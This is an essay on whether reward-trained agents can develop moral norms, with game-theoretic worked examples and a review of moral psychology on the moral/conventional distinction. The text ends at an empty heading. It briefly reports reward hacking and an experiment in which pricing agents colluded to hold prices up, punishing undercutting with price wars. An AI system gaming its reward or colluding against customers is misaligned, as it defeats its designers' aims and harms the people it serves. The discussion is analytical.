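# Can Moral Norms Emerge Among Reward-Driven Agents, and How Could We Recognise Them?

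## What are reward-driven agents, norms and proxies?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical score. Engineers use it to train game-playing programs, robots and language models. When several such programs act in the same world, each learning from its own score, the group can settle into regular patterns of behaviour. Its members may take turns at a shared resource or retaliate against one that takes too much. Human groups do this too, and people call some of the resulting rules moral norms. The question is whether the programs' rules could ever be moral norms too, and how an observer would know.

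The idea of teaching machines morality through reward dates back to at least 2009. In *The Challenge of Moral Machines*, published that year, the Yale ethicist Wendell Wallach described a "bottom-up" approach in which a machine tries various courses of action, "is rewarded for morally praiseworthy behavior, and learns". In this approach, somebody has already decided what is praiseworthy. In a group of learners, a rule might instead take hold that no designer wrote down. In intermediate cases, a designer gives each agent some concern for others and leaves the group to work out what follows.

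### Learning from reward

Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length survey, sets out the basic scheme. An agent, which may be a robot or a few lines of code, observes the state of its environment and takes an action. The state changes, and the agent receives a number, the reward. The rule that leads from what the agent observes to what it does is its policy, written π. Learning consists in changing the policy so as to raise the expected sum of rewards:

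$$V_\pi(s_0) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} R(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

Here $s_0$ is the starting state, $R(s_t, a_t)$ is the reward for taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all random outcomes, weighted by their probability.

In Q-learning, a popular method, the agent keeps an estimate of how much reward will follow from each action in each state. *Hybrid Approaches for Moral Value Alignment in AI Agents* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2023) describes how the agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate but occasionally picks one at random, in case it has missed a better one. Rewards far in the future count for less than rewards soon. Such an agent is "reward-driven" only in the sense that reward determines which behaviour the training strengthens. This does not imply that the agent wants reward or has any notion of it.

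Language models first learn to predict text, and developers then often adjust them with rewards, such as rewards based on how people rank their answers. Unlike a Q-learner that starts with two actions and an empty table of estimates, a language model has learned from a great deal of human writing about right and wrong before it receives its first reward. A norm it follows may therefore come from that writing rather than have emerged through the rewards.

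When several agents learn together, each agent's environment changes as the others learn. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) treats this *non-stationarity* as the fundamental difference between single-agent and multi-agent learning. An agent can keep the same policy and still see its expected reward rise or fall because the others have changed theirs. Its best policy changes too, which *Game Theory and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls the "moving target problem". In *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) conclude that good performance depends on which equilibrium the whole system reaches, rather than on any one policy. There are generally several equilibria, some much worse for the participants than others.

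### The Prisoner's Dilemma and equilibrium

A small game makes this precise. Two players each choose, at the same moment and without communicating, to cooperate or to defect. These are the payoffs that Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023), in *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, gave to their learning agents, with the row player's payoff first:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
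|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Defect** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If the other player cooperates, a player gets 3 for cooperating and 4 for defecting. If the other defects, the player gets 1 for cooperating and 2 for defecting. Defecting brings more in both cases, and Tennant and colleagues call the motive for it greed in the first case and fear in the second. Since both players face the same rewards, both defect and get 2 each, although they could have had 3 each by cooperating. This is a social dilemma, a situation in which each agent gains by acting selfishly but all do worse if all act that way.

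Mutual defection is also an *equilibrium*, a pattern of behaviour from which no agent gains by departing alone. A player who switches to cooperation while the other keeps defecting drops from 2 to 1. No other cell of the table is an equilibrium. From mutual cooperation, either player can rise from 3 to 4 by defecting, and where only one player cooperates, that player can rise from 1 to 2 by defecting. An equilibrium is stable in this sense, but it isn't necessarily good for the players. Here, both would prefer mutual cooperation.

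Other games have more than one equilibrium. Raising the payoff for mutual cooperation from 3 to 5, with the rest of the table unchanged, produces the Stag Hunt, which Tennant and colleagues also used. A player who defects on a cooperator now gets 4 instead of 5, so mutual cooperation is stable. Mutual defection is also stable, because a lone cooperator still gets only 1. Two pairs of identical learners could therefore end up behaving in opposite ways, one pair cooperating and the other defecting, with each learner making the best response to its partner.

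In these experiments each pair played 10,000 rounds, and each player could see what both had done in the previous round. A player could therefore follow a policy such as "cooperate unless the other has just defected", which at least resembles punishment. This does not guarantee cooperation. In their survey of methods, Tennant and colleagues observe that learners trained only on their own game reward often end up defecting, whereas people who play the same games find ways to cooperate.

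One response is to change the reward. Tennant and colleagues distinguish the game reward, which is the payoff in the table, from an *intrinsic reward*, a term the designer supplies to represent a moral concern, such as the other player's payoff or equality between the two players. When a reward contains several terms, each has a *weight*, a number that sets how much it counts relative to the others.

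### Twelve units between two workers

Suppose two workers have 12 units to divide, and the first did two thirds of the work. An equal split gives them 6 each. A split by desert, in proportion to the work, gives 8 to the first and 4 to the second. If the first worker is an altruist and decides the split, they may keep 3 and give away 9, which is more than the second worker would get under either rule. If the second worker is the altruist and decides the split, the first may get 10.

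*Altruism* is positive weight on another's welfare. It doesn't settle how to divide the money, because that depends on who is giving and how much weight they place on the other's welfare. *Fairness* is concern with how benefits and burdens are divided, and both 6/6 and 8/4 could be considered fair. *Justice* is concern with what each person is due, which here points towards 8/4 if what people are due depends on their work. Justice also covers the response to wrongdoing. If the second worker had lied about the hours, neither rule of division would settle whether repayment or a penalty was due. An agent that cared only about the total would have no reason to prefer any split, since every split adds up to 12.

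Authors use these words differently, and the differences can mislead readers. Tennant and colleagues, for example, mention fairness as a virtue and then build an agent whose reward measures how equal the two payoffs are. In the case of the two workers, that agent would favour 6/6, which many people would call unfair to the one who did most of the work. "Justice" is also used in different ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Morality* cites the philosopher John Rawls's distinction between the general concept of justice and the various detailed conceptions of it. Two people can agree that justice means giving each person their due and still disagree about whether the first worker is due 6 or 8. So when a paper reports that its agents learned to be fair, it helps to check what the reward measured.

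### Norms, conventions, sanctions and proxies

A *norm* is a pattern of conduct that members of a group maintain by how they react to conformity and violation. For example, people queue at a bakery partly because others complain when someone walks straight to the counter. Regular behaviour alone does not make a norm. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) illustrates this with a case from earlier work on animals. If every animal in a dry landscape drinks at the same water source, their behaviour is highly regular, but the landscape explains it.

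The complaint is a *sanction*, and so is a word of thanks to the customer who says "she was before me", since sanctions include rewards as well as punishments. Sanctions change the payoffs. Suppose that in the Prisoner's Dilemma above, whoever defects against a cooperator loses 2 units through the reactions of others. Exploiting a cooperator now brings 4 − 2 = 2, less than the 3 from cooperating, so mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium alongside mutual defection. Anagnou and Salge cite the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri for the general point that norms can turn a game in which defection is the only equilibrium into one with several. It is harder to say who would impose the sanction and what they would give up to do it.

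A *convention* is a norm that could just as well have been different. The standard example is which side of the road people drive on, since left and right work equally well and each country's choice goes back to historical precedent. A less obvious example is how landowners and labourers share a crop. Anagnou and Salge cite survey data from over 300 Indian villages, where almost everyone within a village used the same terms, but the terms differed between villages with similar soil and rainfall. A villager might well regard the local share as simply the fair one. If so, a convention can look like a requirement of fairness to the people who follow it, which makes it harder to sort norms into kinds by watching.

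*The fitness landscape of social norms in social dilemmas* (2026) defines a social norm as a belief about an interaction, to which an agent can subscribe. A norm in this sense could exist even if nobody enforced it. If norms are defined by behaviour instead, a group could have a norm that none of its members have any beliefs about. The behavioural definition seems to suit simple learners better, because it is hard to attribute beliefs to a table of estimated rewards.

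A *proxy* is something an agent tracks or produces that usually accompanies an aim but can occur without it. Exam marks are a proxy for understanding, but a pupil can raise them by memorising past papers without understanding more. In reinforcement learning, this problem is called reward hacking, which Tennant and colleagues describe as learning misaligned policies through a reward that only approximates what the designer meant. This can easily happen with a moral aim, as when an agent's reward measures equality of payoffs. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each player 3, and mutual defection gives each player 2. Both outcomes are equal, so the reward does not favour mutual cooperation over mutual defection.

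Proxies also make it hard for an observer to tell what an agent has learned. When two workers have contributed the same amount, an equal split and a split by desert are both 6/6. Someone who watched an agent divide a thousand such harvests could not tell whether it had learned equality, desert, or simply to halve things. Only cases with unequal contributions would separate these possibilities.

### Two senses of "moral"

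Anagnou and Salge recount an experiment in which Calvano and colleagues (2020) let reinforcement learners set prices in a simulated market. The learners came to keep prices above the competitive level and to punish deviations with temporary price wars. Even if this is a norm enforced by sanctions, most people would hesitate to call it moral, for one of two different reasons. They might think it is a bad rule because customers pay more, or they might think it is the wrong kind of rule because it is only a business strategy.

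The word "moral" has a descriptive and a normative sense. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, "morality" in the descriptive sense refers to codes of conduct that a group puts forward or an individual accepts. An anthropologist uses the word this way when reporting the morality of a society. In the normative sense, it refers to a code that all rational people would put forward under specified conditions. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Morality* puts the contrast more plainly, as one between what is actually good or bad and what people judge to be so. Similarly, one can ask what people regard as food, or what they would regard as food if they were rational and fully informed.

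The two senses commit a speaker to different things. Someone who reports that a group's morality puts loyalty to its members above harm to outsiders, and who does not belong to the group, takes on no view about how to behave. Someone who says that loyalty really is more important does take on such a view. A *moral norm*, in the descriptive sense, is accordingly a norm of the moral kind, whether its content is admirable or appalling. The question of whether moral norms can emerge among artificial agents concerns this sense first. A society of programs that shunned any member for helping an outsider might have a moral norm, and a bad one. (The vocabulary is treacherous here, because writers such as Anagnou and Salge call a regularity "normative" when a group maintains it, with no suggestion that it is right.)

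The descriptive sense of morality cannot include every code that a group puts forward, because even small societies sometimes distinguish morality from etiquette, law and religion. Philosophers and psychologists disagree about what separates morality from these other codes.

### Functional morality

People also dispute whether anything without experience or understanding could have a morality at all. Wallach and the philosopher Colin Allen introduced the term *functional morality*, which lets us discuss the behaviour without settling that dispute. According to Wallach in *The Conscience Of The Machine*, a machine is *operationally* moral as long as its designers can foresee every situation it will meet and build in the right response. Once they can no longer predict how it will behave with new inputs, it needs functional morality, which means it must "process an array of moral considerations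 in the selection of a course of action". The magazine Yale Scientific describes the two dimensions behind this distinction, autonomy and ethical sensitivity. A hammer has neither. A thermostat has a little autonomy, since it can turn on a furnace, but it is sensitive only to temperature.

Such machines were still largely a prospect when Wallach was writing. The condition that designers cannot foresee the behaviour now holds for any language model in general use. Determining whether a given system also weighs moral considerations requires evidence beyond its unpredictability.

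In a slightly broader sense, functional morality covers behaviour and control that serve the function of morality, whether or not the agent has experience or understanding. In a passage from their book, which Wallach (2010) read to a colloquium, Wallach and Allen suggest that artificial moral agents might succeed without ever being responsible for anything, just as chess programs win tournaments and "never get credit for doing so". Scheessele (2018), in *A Framework for Grounding the Moral Status of Intelligent Machines*, later gave the term more weight by making functional morality the threshold at which people could begin to have obligations towards a machine.

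Wallach and Vallor raise one of the main doubts about the engineering approach in *Moral machines*. They argue that the concepts computer scientists find convenient, such as utility functions and agent preferences, have no intrinsic ethical significance. If they are right, a term for equality in an agent's reward is no more moral in itself than a term for speed, and something other than the reward must make a norm moral.

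## What makes a norm a moral one?

A child may learn not to hit other children, not to wear pyjamas to school, and not to eat some food that the family's religion forbids. Many people would call the first rule moral and the second a mere convention, and would hesitate over the third. An account of what makes a norm moral has to classify all three, and the food rule is usually the hardest. On some accounts, a group has moral norms if it behaves in a certain way, while others require its members to have feelings or reasons. So a group of learning programs might have moral norms on one account and be incapable of them on another.

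The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction* describes how dozens of philosophers tried to define morality in the second half of the twentieth century without coming close to agreement. They wanted to distinguish moral judgements, whether correct or not, from judgements of prudence, taste, law or religion. In the 1970s the psychologist Elliot Turiel built an experiment on a few of their proposals.

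### The form of the judgement

Earlier psychologists, notably Turiel's teacher Lawrence Kohlberg, had thought that young children see all rules alike, as things that adults punish them for breaking. Turiel doubted this. In the studies that followed, a researcher tells a child about somebody who breaks a rule and asks whether that was wrong. If the child says yes, the researcher asks why, whether it would still be wrong if the teacher said there was no rule against it, and whether it would be wrong at another school or in another country. Turiel classifies the judgement as moral if the child thinks the act would be wrong whatever the teacher said and wherever it happened, and as conventional if the child thinks its wrongness depends on the teacher and is limited to that school. Turiel and his followers also expected children to see moral offences as more serious than conventional ones, and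 to explain them by harm, injustice or rights.

Most children could make this distinction by their fourth birthday. They held that hitting is wrong even without a rule against it, because it hurts, but that wearing pyjamas to school or chewing gum in class is wrong only where a rule forbids it. Later studies found the same pattern in many countries and religions, and among children with autism. But when Turiel and Larry Nucci questioned orthodox Jewish children in 1993, the children held that various religious rules did not depend on authority, yet did not generalise them to everyone. A food rule seen this way fits only half of the moral pattern.

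A program without feelings could satisfy these criteria. It would have to keep from hitting even after the authority withdraws the rule, and even among strangers who hit each other freely. Who the authority is, though, is less obvious. If it is the designer, who controls the reward, then a program that unlearns the rule once the reward changes would seem to fail. But a child might also fail if its parents spent years praising it for hitting.

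Nearly all the harmful acts in this research were the kind that happen in a schoolyard, even in a study of imprisoned murderers. Kelly, Stich and colleagues (2007), in *Harm, Affect, and the Moral/Conventional Distinction*, tried acts from adult life as well. Each of 1,635 adults read a short story online, answered whether the act was OK and rated how bad it was, and then did the same for an altered version. In six of the nine sets of stories, the versions differed in whether an authority had prohibited the act:

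| Act | OK when not prohibited | OK when prohibited |
|---|---|---|
| Physical abuse of military trainees | 58% | 9% |
| Hitting | 52% | 14% |
| A teacher spanking a pupil | 44% | 5% |
| Whipping | 22% | 6% |
| Abuse of prisoners | 15% | 1% |
| Hair-pulling | 14% | 4% |

Even for hitting, which is supposed to be a model case of breaking a moral rule, judgments with and without a prohibition differed by 38 percentage points. Since each participant judged both versions, at least 38% must have changed their answer because of the prohibition. Judgments also depended on when the act took place. Many participants accepted a ship's officer giving a drunken sailor five lashes 300 years ago, but not in 2004.

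The table also partly supports Turiel. Even with no prohibition in place, 78% condemned whipping, 85% condemned the abuse of prisoners and 86% condemned hair-pulling. The two versions of a story can also differ in more than the authority's opinion. A sergeant who abuses trainees against orders is also disobeying, and a teacher whose principal allows spanking is arguably administering a punishment rather than attacking a child. In all but three of the scenarios, the order of the two versions affected the answers, and Kelly and colleagues say it is unclear how to interpret this. Sousa, Holbrook and Piazza published several criticisms of the argument, and Stich, Fessler and Kelly replied in *On the Morality of Harm*. It seems fair to conclude that people often treat rules against harm as independent of authority, but that this tendency is too uneven to serve as a definition.

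### Harm, fairness and welfare

Moral rules can also be identified by what they are about. Turiel also held that moral judgements concern justice, rights and welfare. The list began in 1977 with justice alone and now often includes fairness and equality. By this test, the rule about hitting is moral and the one about pyjamas is not. The food rule should not count as moral either, since a meal does not normally injure anybody.

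The anthropologist Richard Shweder and colleagues tested this in 1987 with Hindus who lived around a temple in the Indian city of Bhubaneswar and with Christians and Jews in Chicago. In one story, an eldest son has a haircut and eats chicken the day after his father's death. In another, a widow eats fish two or three times a week. The Americans saw nothing wrong with either act. The Indians thought both quite serious and, by Shweder's version of the questions, moral offences. Turiel and colleagues replied that the Indian participants believed the chicken would keep the father's soul from salvation, and that fish, a "hot" food, might lead the widow to have sex, offend her husband's spirit and bring great suffering. Given these beliefs, they argued, the meals do injure somebody, so the two groups disagree about the facts rather than about what morality covers.

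Jonathan Haidt and colleagues therefore asked people directly whether anyone was hurt. In one story, a family cooks and eats its dog after a car has killed it. People in the Brazilian city of Recife were more likely to moralise acts like this than people in Philadelphia. Social status made a larger difference than city, with people of low status more likely to moralise than people of high status. But one of Haidt's two questions for identifying a moral judgement was whether someone should stop or punish the offender, and Turiel's school rejects that question because people punish breaches of convention too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Berniūnas and colleagues (2016 and 2020) used questions much closer to Turiel's, and their participants still gave the moral pattern of answers for many acts they called harmless.

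Other evidence supports the link with harm. The philosopher Shaun Nichols found that people treat spitting in one's own glass at a dinner party much like a moral offence, even if the host allows it, and he attributed this to disgust. Royzman, Leeman and Baron repeated the study in 2009 and asked whether the spitting had negatively affected anyone; 71% thought it had. Royzman et al. (2011) note that perceived harm predicted the moral response to spitting and to sibling incest better than negative feeling did.

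A definition of moral norms based on harm can end up covering every norm. If disgusted guests count as victims, so do classmates who can't concentrate next to a child in pyjamas. Royzman answers that the classmates suffer only because of a custom that people could change, whereas a punch hurts under any custom. That seems right, but not everyone reasons this way. In a 2014 study by Royzman, Landy and Goodwin, people with low scores on a test of reflective thinking were more likely to think that wearing pyjamas to work would be wrong even in a culture that had agreed to allow it.

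On this view, a learning system would have moral norms if its rules depended on the welfare of others, so that it reacted more strongly when a victim lost more and did not enforce a rule when nobody lost anything. The agent that judges would not need feelings, but the victim might. If one program takes 2 points from another that experiences nothing, it is doubtful that this harms anyone, just as capturing a chess piece harms no one. This doubt does not arise when the programs' rules protect people.

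### What the rules are for

Some philosophers and anthropologists define morality by its function in society. Kitcher (2012), in *Précis of The Ethical Project*, starts from altruism and its limits. He defines a psychological altruist as an animal that adjusts its wishes, emotions and intentions to those it perceives in others, and not in the hope of a later benefit. Chimpanzees sometimes do this, but they also ignore one another's wishes when something tempting is at hand, and then need long bouts of grooming to restore peace. On Kitcher's account, our ancestors learned to hold back from the kinds of action that caused trouble, at first simply out of fear. The earliest rules probably required sharing and forbade violence. Adams (2012), in *Genealogies of Ethics*, considers this picture of ethics as a social technology to be Kitcher's most useful contribution.

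The rule against hitting is then among the oldest moral norms. The pyjama rule has no obvious place in this account, since a child in pyjamas isn't usually disregarding anyone's wishes. Food taboos are harder to classify. Kitcher suggests that successful groups increased obedience by adding fear of ancestors, spirits and gods to the fear of one another. A food taboo can rely on the same fear without remedying any failure of altruism. A strictly functional account would not count such a taboo as moral, even though it is enforced in the same way as a moral norm.

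Kitcher presents much of this history only as a possibility, because little evidence survives from the period. *The Ethical Project*, a review of the full book, finds the proposed original function promising but considers it difficult to say whether it is the right one. The function's scope also depends on how serious a failure of altruism must be to count. If every unmet wish counts, the function covers far more than the fights that might have broken up a small band.

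A program trained on reward can easily learn to avoid what gets it punished, which resembles Kitcher's starting point. It is less clear whether the program has any altruism for the rules to extend, because the definition mentions wishes and emotions. A group without feelings could meet a looser version, which would require only that agents sometimes fail to respond to one another's interests and that the rule makes such failures rarer.

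Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019), in *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, widen the function of morality from altruism to cooperation in general. They take seven kinds of cooperation from game theory and match each to a part of morality: helping kin, loyalty to one's group, reciprocity, bravery, respect for superiors, fair division and respect for property. Bravery and respect for superiors count as cooperation because rivals who settle a dispute by display avoid a more damaging fight. If the theory is right, no society should regard any of the seven as bad in itself. To check, they searched anthropologists' reports on 60 societies and read 3,460 paragraphs. They found 962 cases in which a report described one of the behaviours as morally good or bad, and in 961 it was good. The exception comes from Chuuk, in the Pacific, where one report describes open theft as admirable because it shows dominance.

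The survey is less decisive than it looks, because the coders counted the mere mention of "family loyalty" or "property rights" as a sign of approval, and the average society had evidence for only 4.4 of the seven behaviours. A bigger limitation is that Curry and colleagues checked only whether people approve of cooperative behaviours, not how much of what people approve or condemn is cooperative. So the survey is good evidence that people nearly everywhere think cooperation is good, but it leaves open whether morality includes other things.

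Food taboos can be seen as rules about purity. Curry and colleagues see no stated connection between purity and cooperation, and predict that purity will not form a moral domain of its own. But their examples of group loyalty include "adopting local conventions", which could cover a group's food taboo or a school's dress rule. On this reading, the theory makes all three rules moral, and morality and convention differ only as kinds of cooperation.

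Programs can satisfy this account more easily than any other, because game theory describes the problems of cooperation without mentioning minds. Two learners that settle on "cooperate unless the other has just defected" have a sort of reciprocity. Curry and colleagues also expect people to evaluate and police one another's cooperation, so a group would need to react to defectors in some way. The price-setting programs that answered undercutting with price wars seem to qualify. Curry and colleagues discuss a similar case, thieves who loyally rob a bank together, and predict that people will condemn such loyalty only because it defeats some larger cooperation. The programs' rule could then be a moral norm among sellers.

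### Guilt, resentment and the idea of a prohibition

A group can cooperate smoothly without anyone in it thinking that defection is wrong. For the philosopher Richard Joyce, to judge an act morally wrong is to regard it as prohibited, so that anyone who does it anyway deserves a bad response. A parent who feeds a child out of love need not think that neglect is forbidden. A child who never hits because seeing others cry upsets them has a kind disposition, but not yet a moral rule against hitting. By the same reasoning, an agent whose reward includes a positive weight on another's payoff may help reliably without making any moral judgements.

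Joyce also argues that some of the emotions that motivate moral conduct, above all guilt, require language. Metapsychology's review of Joyce's *The Evolution of Morality* suggests that this may be too strict, and cites the writer Temple Grandin's view that people without language can have morality even though they lack words like "just" and "unjust". If Joyce is right, simple learners without language cannot feel guilt. Language models have the vocabulary of prohibition, but that is not enough for guilt.

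Guilt is even more central to Allan Gibbard's 1990 theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes. It holds that an act is morally wrong if it would be rational for the person who did it to feel guilty and for others to resent them, whether or not anyone actually does. A child who hits another has reason to feel guilty and the victim has reason to feel resentment, whereas a child who turns up in pyjamas has reason to be embarrassed at most. Someone who secretly eats a forbidden dish may well feel guilty, but others can reasonably resent it only if they think it wrongs somebody, as it would wrong the dead father in Bhubaneswar.

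Nichols objects that this is too sophisticated. Children don't understand guilt until about seven, but they pass Turiel's test by four, so they must be able to make moral judgements without judging that guilt is appropriate. The objection works only if passing Turiel's test amounts to making a moral judgement, and Kelly and colleagues' results on hitting give some reason to doubt that.

An agent without feelings might satisfy Gibbard's account by judging that guilt is warranted without feeling it, much as someone who never gets angry can see that an insult calls for anger. This works better when the agent judges people than when it judges itself, since it is odd to call guilt rational for something that cannot feel guilty. Research on psychopaths, who show little guilt or remorse, offers some human evidence. In a 1995 study of prisoners, ten psychopaths responded to moral and conventional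 offences in the same way, and some philosophers concluded that psychopaths don't really make moral judgements. But when Aharoni and colleagues gave a modified test to 109 offenders in 2012, an offender's psychopathy score did not predict performance. People with little guilt can apparently learn to tell moral offences from conventional ones. But psychopaths do have other feelings, so this is weak evidence about a program that has none.

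### The reason for holding the rule

In *The Moral/Conventional Distinction* (2011), Southwood distinguishes moral from conventional judgements by what the person takes to justify them, rather than by their logical form or subject matter. If one child condemns hitting because it hurts people and another only because their school doesn't allow it, Southwood would count only the first child's judgement as moral. A conventional judgement rests at least partly on a social practice, such as the Oxford custom of passing the port to the left, while a moral judgement can rest on one only in a derivative way. As a review in Jotwell explains, a practice may merely create the conditions in which an independent principle applies. For example, the British practice of driving on the left makes it dangerous to drive on the right there, but the objection to endangering people does not come from the practice.

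Southwood's distinction concerns judgements, but in *Explaining Norms* (2013) Southwood and three co-authors extend it to norms. According to Gaus's review (2014), they hold that a group has a norm if a significant proportion of its members have the corresponding normative attitudes and a significant proportion know this. The norm is moral if the attitudes are moral judgements, and social if they rest on presumed practices. A rule's wording therefore doesn't determine whether it is moral or social. Neighbours have a moral norm if they condemn the widow's meal because of what it will do to her husband's spirit, but a social one if they condemn it because widows around here don't eat fish, and a village could contain both sorts. The norm about pyjamas would normally be social.

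Critics complain that this misclassifies too many familiar rules. Henderson (2014), in a review of *Explaining Norms*, points out that most people who believe in marital fidelity have the institution of marriage in mind, which seems to make fidelity a merely social norm. The exception for derivative cases might make it a moral norm after all, but Henderson worries that the exception could then make most social norms moral, since so many of them rest on concerns about harm, loyalty and fairness. Gaus objects that justice itself may depend on practice. On a view that Gaus finds in Rawls, people have to respect property only if enough others do. *Explaining Norms* does not allow such a norm to be both social and moral. *Moral Accountability and Social Norms*, an essay from *Social Philosophy and Policy*, argues like Gaus that a norm can be both. It holds that resentment is fitting only where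 people can expect one another to recognise a demand, and that shared social norms create this expectation.

On Southwood's account, a simple learner that stores only a table of estimated rewards could not have a moral norm, because the table contains no justifications. A language model can produce justifications, such as that hitting is wrong because it hurts. To have a moral norm, it would have to base its judgement on that reason and not on the fact that people usually condemn hitting. It would not need feelings, because the attitudes that make up a norm can be beliefs or expectations, not only feelings such as resentment.

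### Perhaps "moral" names no single kind

The accounts agree about hitting but disagree about almost every other case. Some philosophers, following Wittgenstein, explain such disagreement by treating "moral" as a family-resemblance term. On this view, moral rules might overlap in seriousness, generality, concern for others and a link with guilt, with no single feature that every moral rule must have.

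Turiel's defenders can answer that science often finds a single kind behind a loose everyday word. Chemists began with obvious samples of gold and discovered what they had in common. Psychologists could likewise begin with obvious moral judgements and discover that they share generality and independence from authority. Victor Kumar, who has developed this defence, allows exceptions, so the orthodox Jewish children and the disgusted dinner guests do not refute it. But it does require the two properties to occur together in most clear cases. The hitting and spanking figures count against that, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the question as open. Researchers have never used Turiel's questions to test most of the gravest offences in other cultures, such as blasphemy, speaking ill of the dead or marrying a cousin.

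Joseph Heath raises a different doubt, suggesting that many philosophers welcomed Turiel's findings because they dislike the idea that moral rules are one kind of social norm, with a good deal in common with etiquette. That idea seems to them to lead to relativism. This motive is a reason to re-examine how much the schoolyard examples can establish, though it doesn't show that the findings are false.

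If the sceptics are right, no single result could show that a group of programs has moral norms. An observer would have to report separately whether the programs keep a rule even when no authority backs it, whether the rule protects anyone's welfare, whether it sustains cooperation, and whether the programs hold it for the right kind of reasons. Programs may also be more likely than people to have some of these features without the others. A child acquires sympathy, guilt, fear of punishment and talk about reasons during one upbringing, which may be why they so often occur together in adults, whereas a designer can give a program just one of them. For example, a group of simple learners could punish every failure to share without having any idea of wrongdoing, and a language model could explain clearly why hitting is wrong without belonging to a group that enforces the rule. Finding one feature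 of morality in such a system is therefore weaker evidence for the rest than it would be in a person.

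## How can justice, fairness and altruism be written into a reward?

Once a moral concern is written into a reward as a formula, we can often work out which behaviour the formula favours before any agent has learned anything. The Prisoner's Dilemma is enough to show how the main formulas differ. The payoffs are again 3 each for mutual cooperation, 2 each for mutual defection, and 4 for defecting on a cooperator, who gets 1.

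### Altruism

An altruistic agent can receive its own payoff plus some multiple of the other's:

$$U = r_{\text{own}} + a\, r_{\text{other}}$$

Here $U$ is the reward the agent learns from, $r_{\text{own}}$ and $r_{\text{other}}$ are the agent's and the other player's payoffs in the game, and $a$ is the weight on the other's payoff. The agent is selfish when $a = 0$ and values the other's payoff as much as its own when $a = 1$.

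If the other player cooperates, the agent's reward is 3 + 3a for cooperating and 4 + a for defecting. If the other player defects, the reward is 1 + 4a for cooperating and 2 + 2a for defecting. In both cases, cooperating lowers the agent's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2, so it gives the higher reward when 2a is greater than 1. Above a = 1/2, the agent therefore does best to cooperate whatever the other player does.

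In *Social Preferences and Cooperation*, Hashidate (2026) derives the thresholds for any Prisoner's Dilemma, and they equal the same ratio of cost to benefit. The ratio can depend on what the other player does. In one example, mutual cooperation gives each player 1 and mutual defection gives each 0, while a lone defector gains 2 and the cooperator loses 2. Cooperating with a cooperator then costs the agent 1 and gives the other player 3, but cooperating with a defector costs 2 and gives only 2. An agent with a = 1/2 should therefore cooperate with a cooperator but not with a defector. Two such agents could settle into either mutual cooperation or mutual defection, and they would be equally altruistic in both cases.

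The threshold also depends on how the designer writes the formula. *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games* (2011) adds a share of the total payoff, rather than of the other agent's payoff, and calculates the smallest share that makes an outcome with the highest total payoff an equilibrium. For our payoffs, this share is 1. An agent that receives its own payoff plus the whole total counts its own payoff twice and the other's once, so it is equivalent to the agent with a = 1/2.

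If the reward is the logarithm of the agent's own payoff plus *a* times the logarithm of the other player's, an extra unit of payoff adds less to the reward when it goes to a player who already has many. The agent then cooperates with a cooperator once *a* exceeds log(4/3)/log 3, or about 0.26, but with a defector only once *a* exceeds 1. *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (2026) derives logarithmic thresholds like these for the Prisoner's Dilemma and for Chicken, a game in which mutual defection is the worst outcome for both players.

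### Fairness

The economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed a well-known formula for fairness in 1999. It lowers a player's reward when payoffs are unequal, with one weight for being behind and another for being ahead. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, adapted it for learning agents. For two players it reads:

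$$U = r_{\text{own}} - \alpha \max(r_{\text{other}} - r_{\text{own}}, 0) - \beta \max(r_{\text{own}} - r_{\text{other}}, 0)$$

max(x, 0) equals x when x is positive and 0 otherwise, so at most one penalty applies at a time. The penalty is α for each unit the agent is behind and β for each unit it is ahead. Hughes and colleagues compare these penalties to envy and guilt. With more players, the formula averages the penalties over all the other players.

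Against a cooperator, the agent gets 3 for cooperating and 4 − 3β for defecting, because defecting puts it 3 units ahead. Cooperating is better if β is above 1/3. Against a defector, the agent gets 1 − 3α for cooperating and 2 for defecting, so defecting is better whenever α is zero or more. Two agents with β above 1/3 therefore have two equilibria, mutual cooperation and mutual defection.

An agent's choice now depends on what it expects the other to do. By Hashidate's formula, an agent with β = 1/2 and no envy should cooperate only if it thinks the other is at least 2/3 likely to cooperate. Adding envy with α = 1/2 raises this threshold to 5/6, because envy makes being exploited worse for the agent.

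A designer can also combine altruism with inequity aversion. Against a cooperator, the agent then gets 3 + 3a for cooperating and 4 + a − 3β for defecting, so cooperating is better when 2a + 3β exceeds 1. Many pairs of weights satisfy this. The table assumes no envy:

| Altruism a | Guilt β | 2a + 3β | Best reply to a cooperator | Best reply to a defector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | Defect | Defect |
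| 0.6 | 0 | 1.2 | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| 0.45 | 0.1 | 1.2 | Cooperate | Defect |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.2 | Cooperate | Defect |
| 0 | 0.4 | 1.2 | Cooperate | Defect |

The last three agents behave identically in this game, although one is mostly altruistic and another has no altruism. An observer would have to watch them play a different game to infer their weights.

Another approach to fairness looks only at whoever has least. Maximin, a principle associated with John Rawls, favours the arrangement whose worst-off member does best. As a reward for two players, it is simply the smaller of the two payoffs:

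$$U = \min(r_{\text{own}}, r_{\text{other}})$$

A maximin reward gives each player 3 for mutual cooperation, 2 for mutual defection and 1 when the players act differently. Each player does best to match the other, so there are again two equilibria. Unlike a reward for equality alone, maximin ranks mutual cooperation above mutual defection. But Rawls applied the principle to the basic institutions of a society, not to each member's every move, so this reward resembles his theory more in form than in content.

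### Justice

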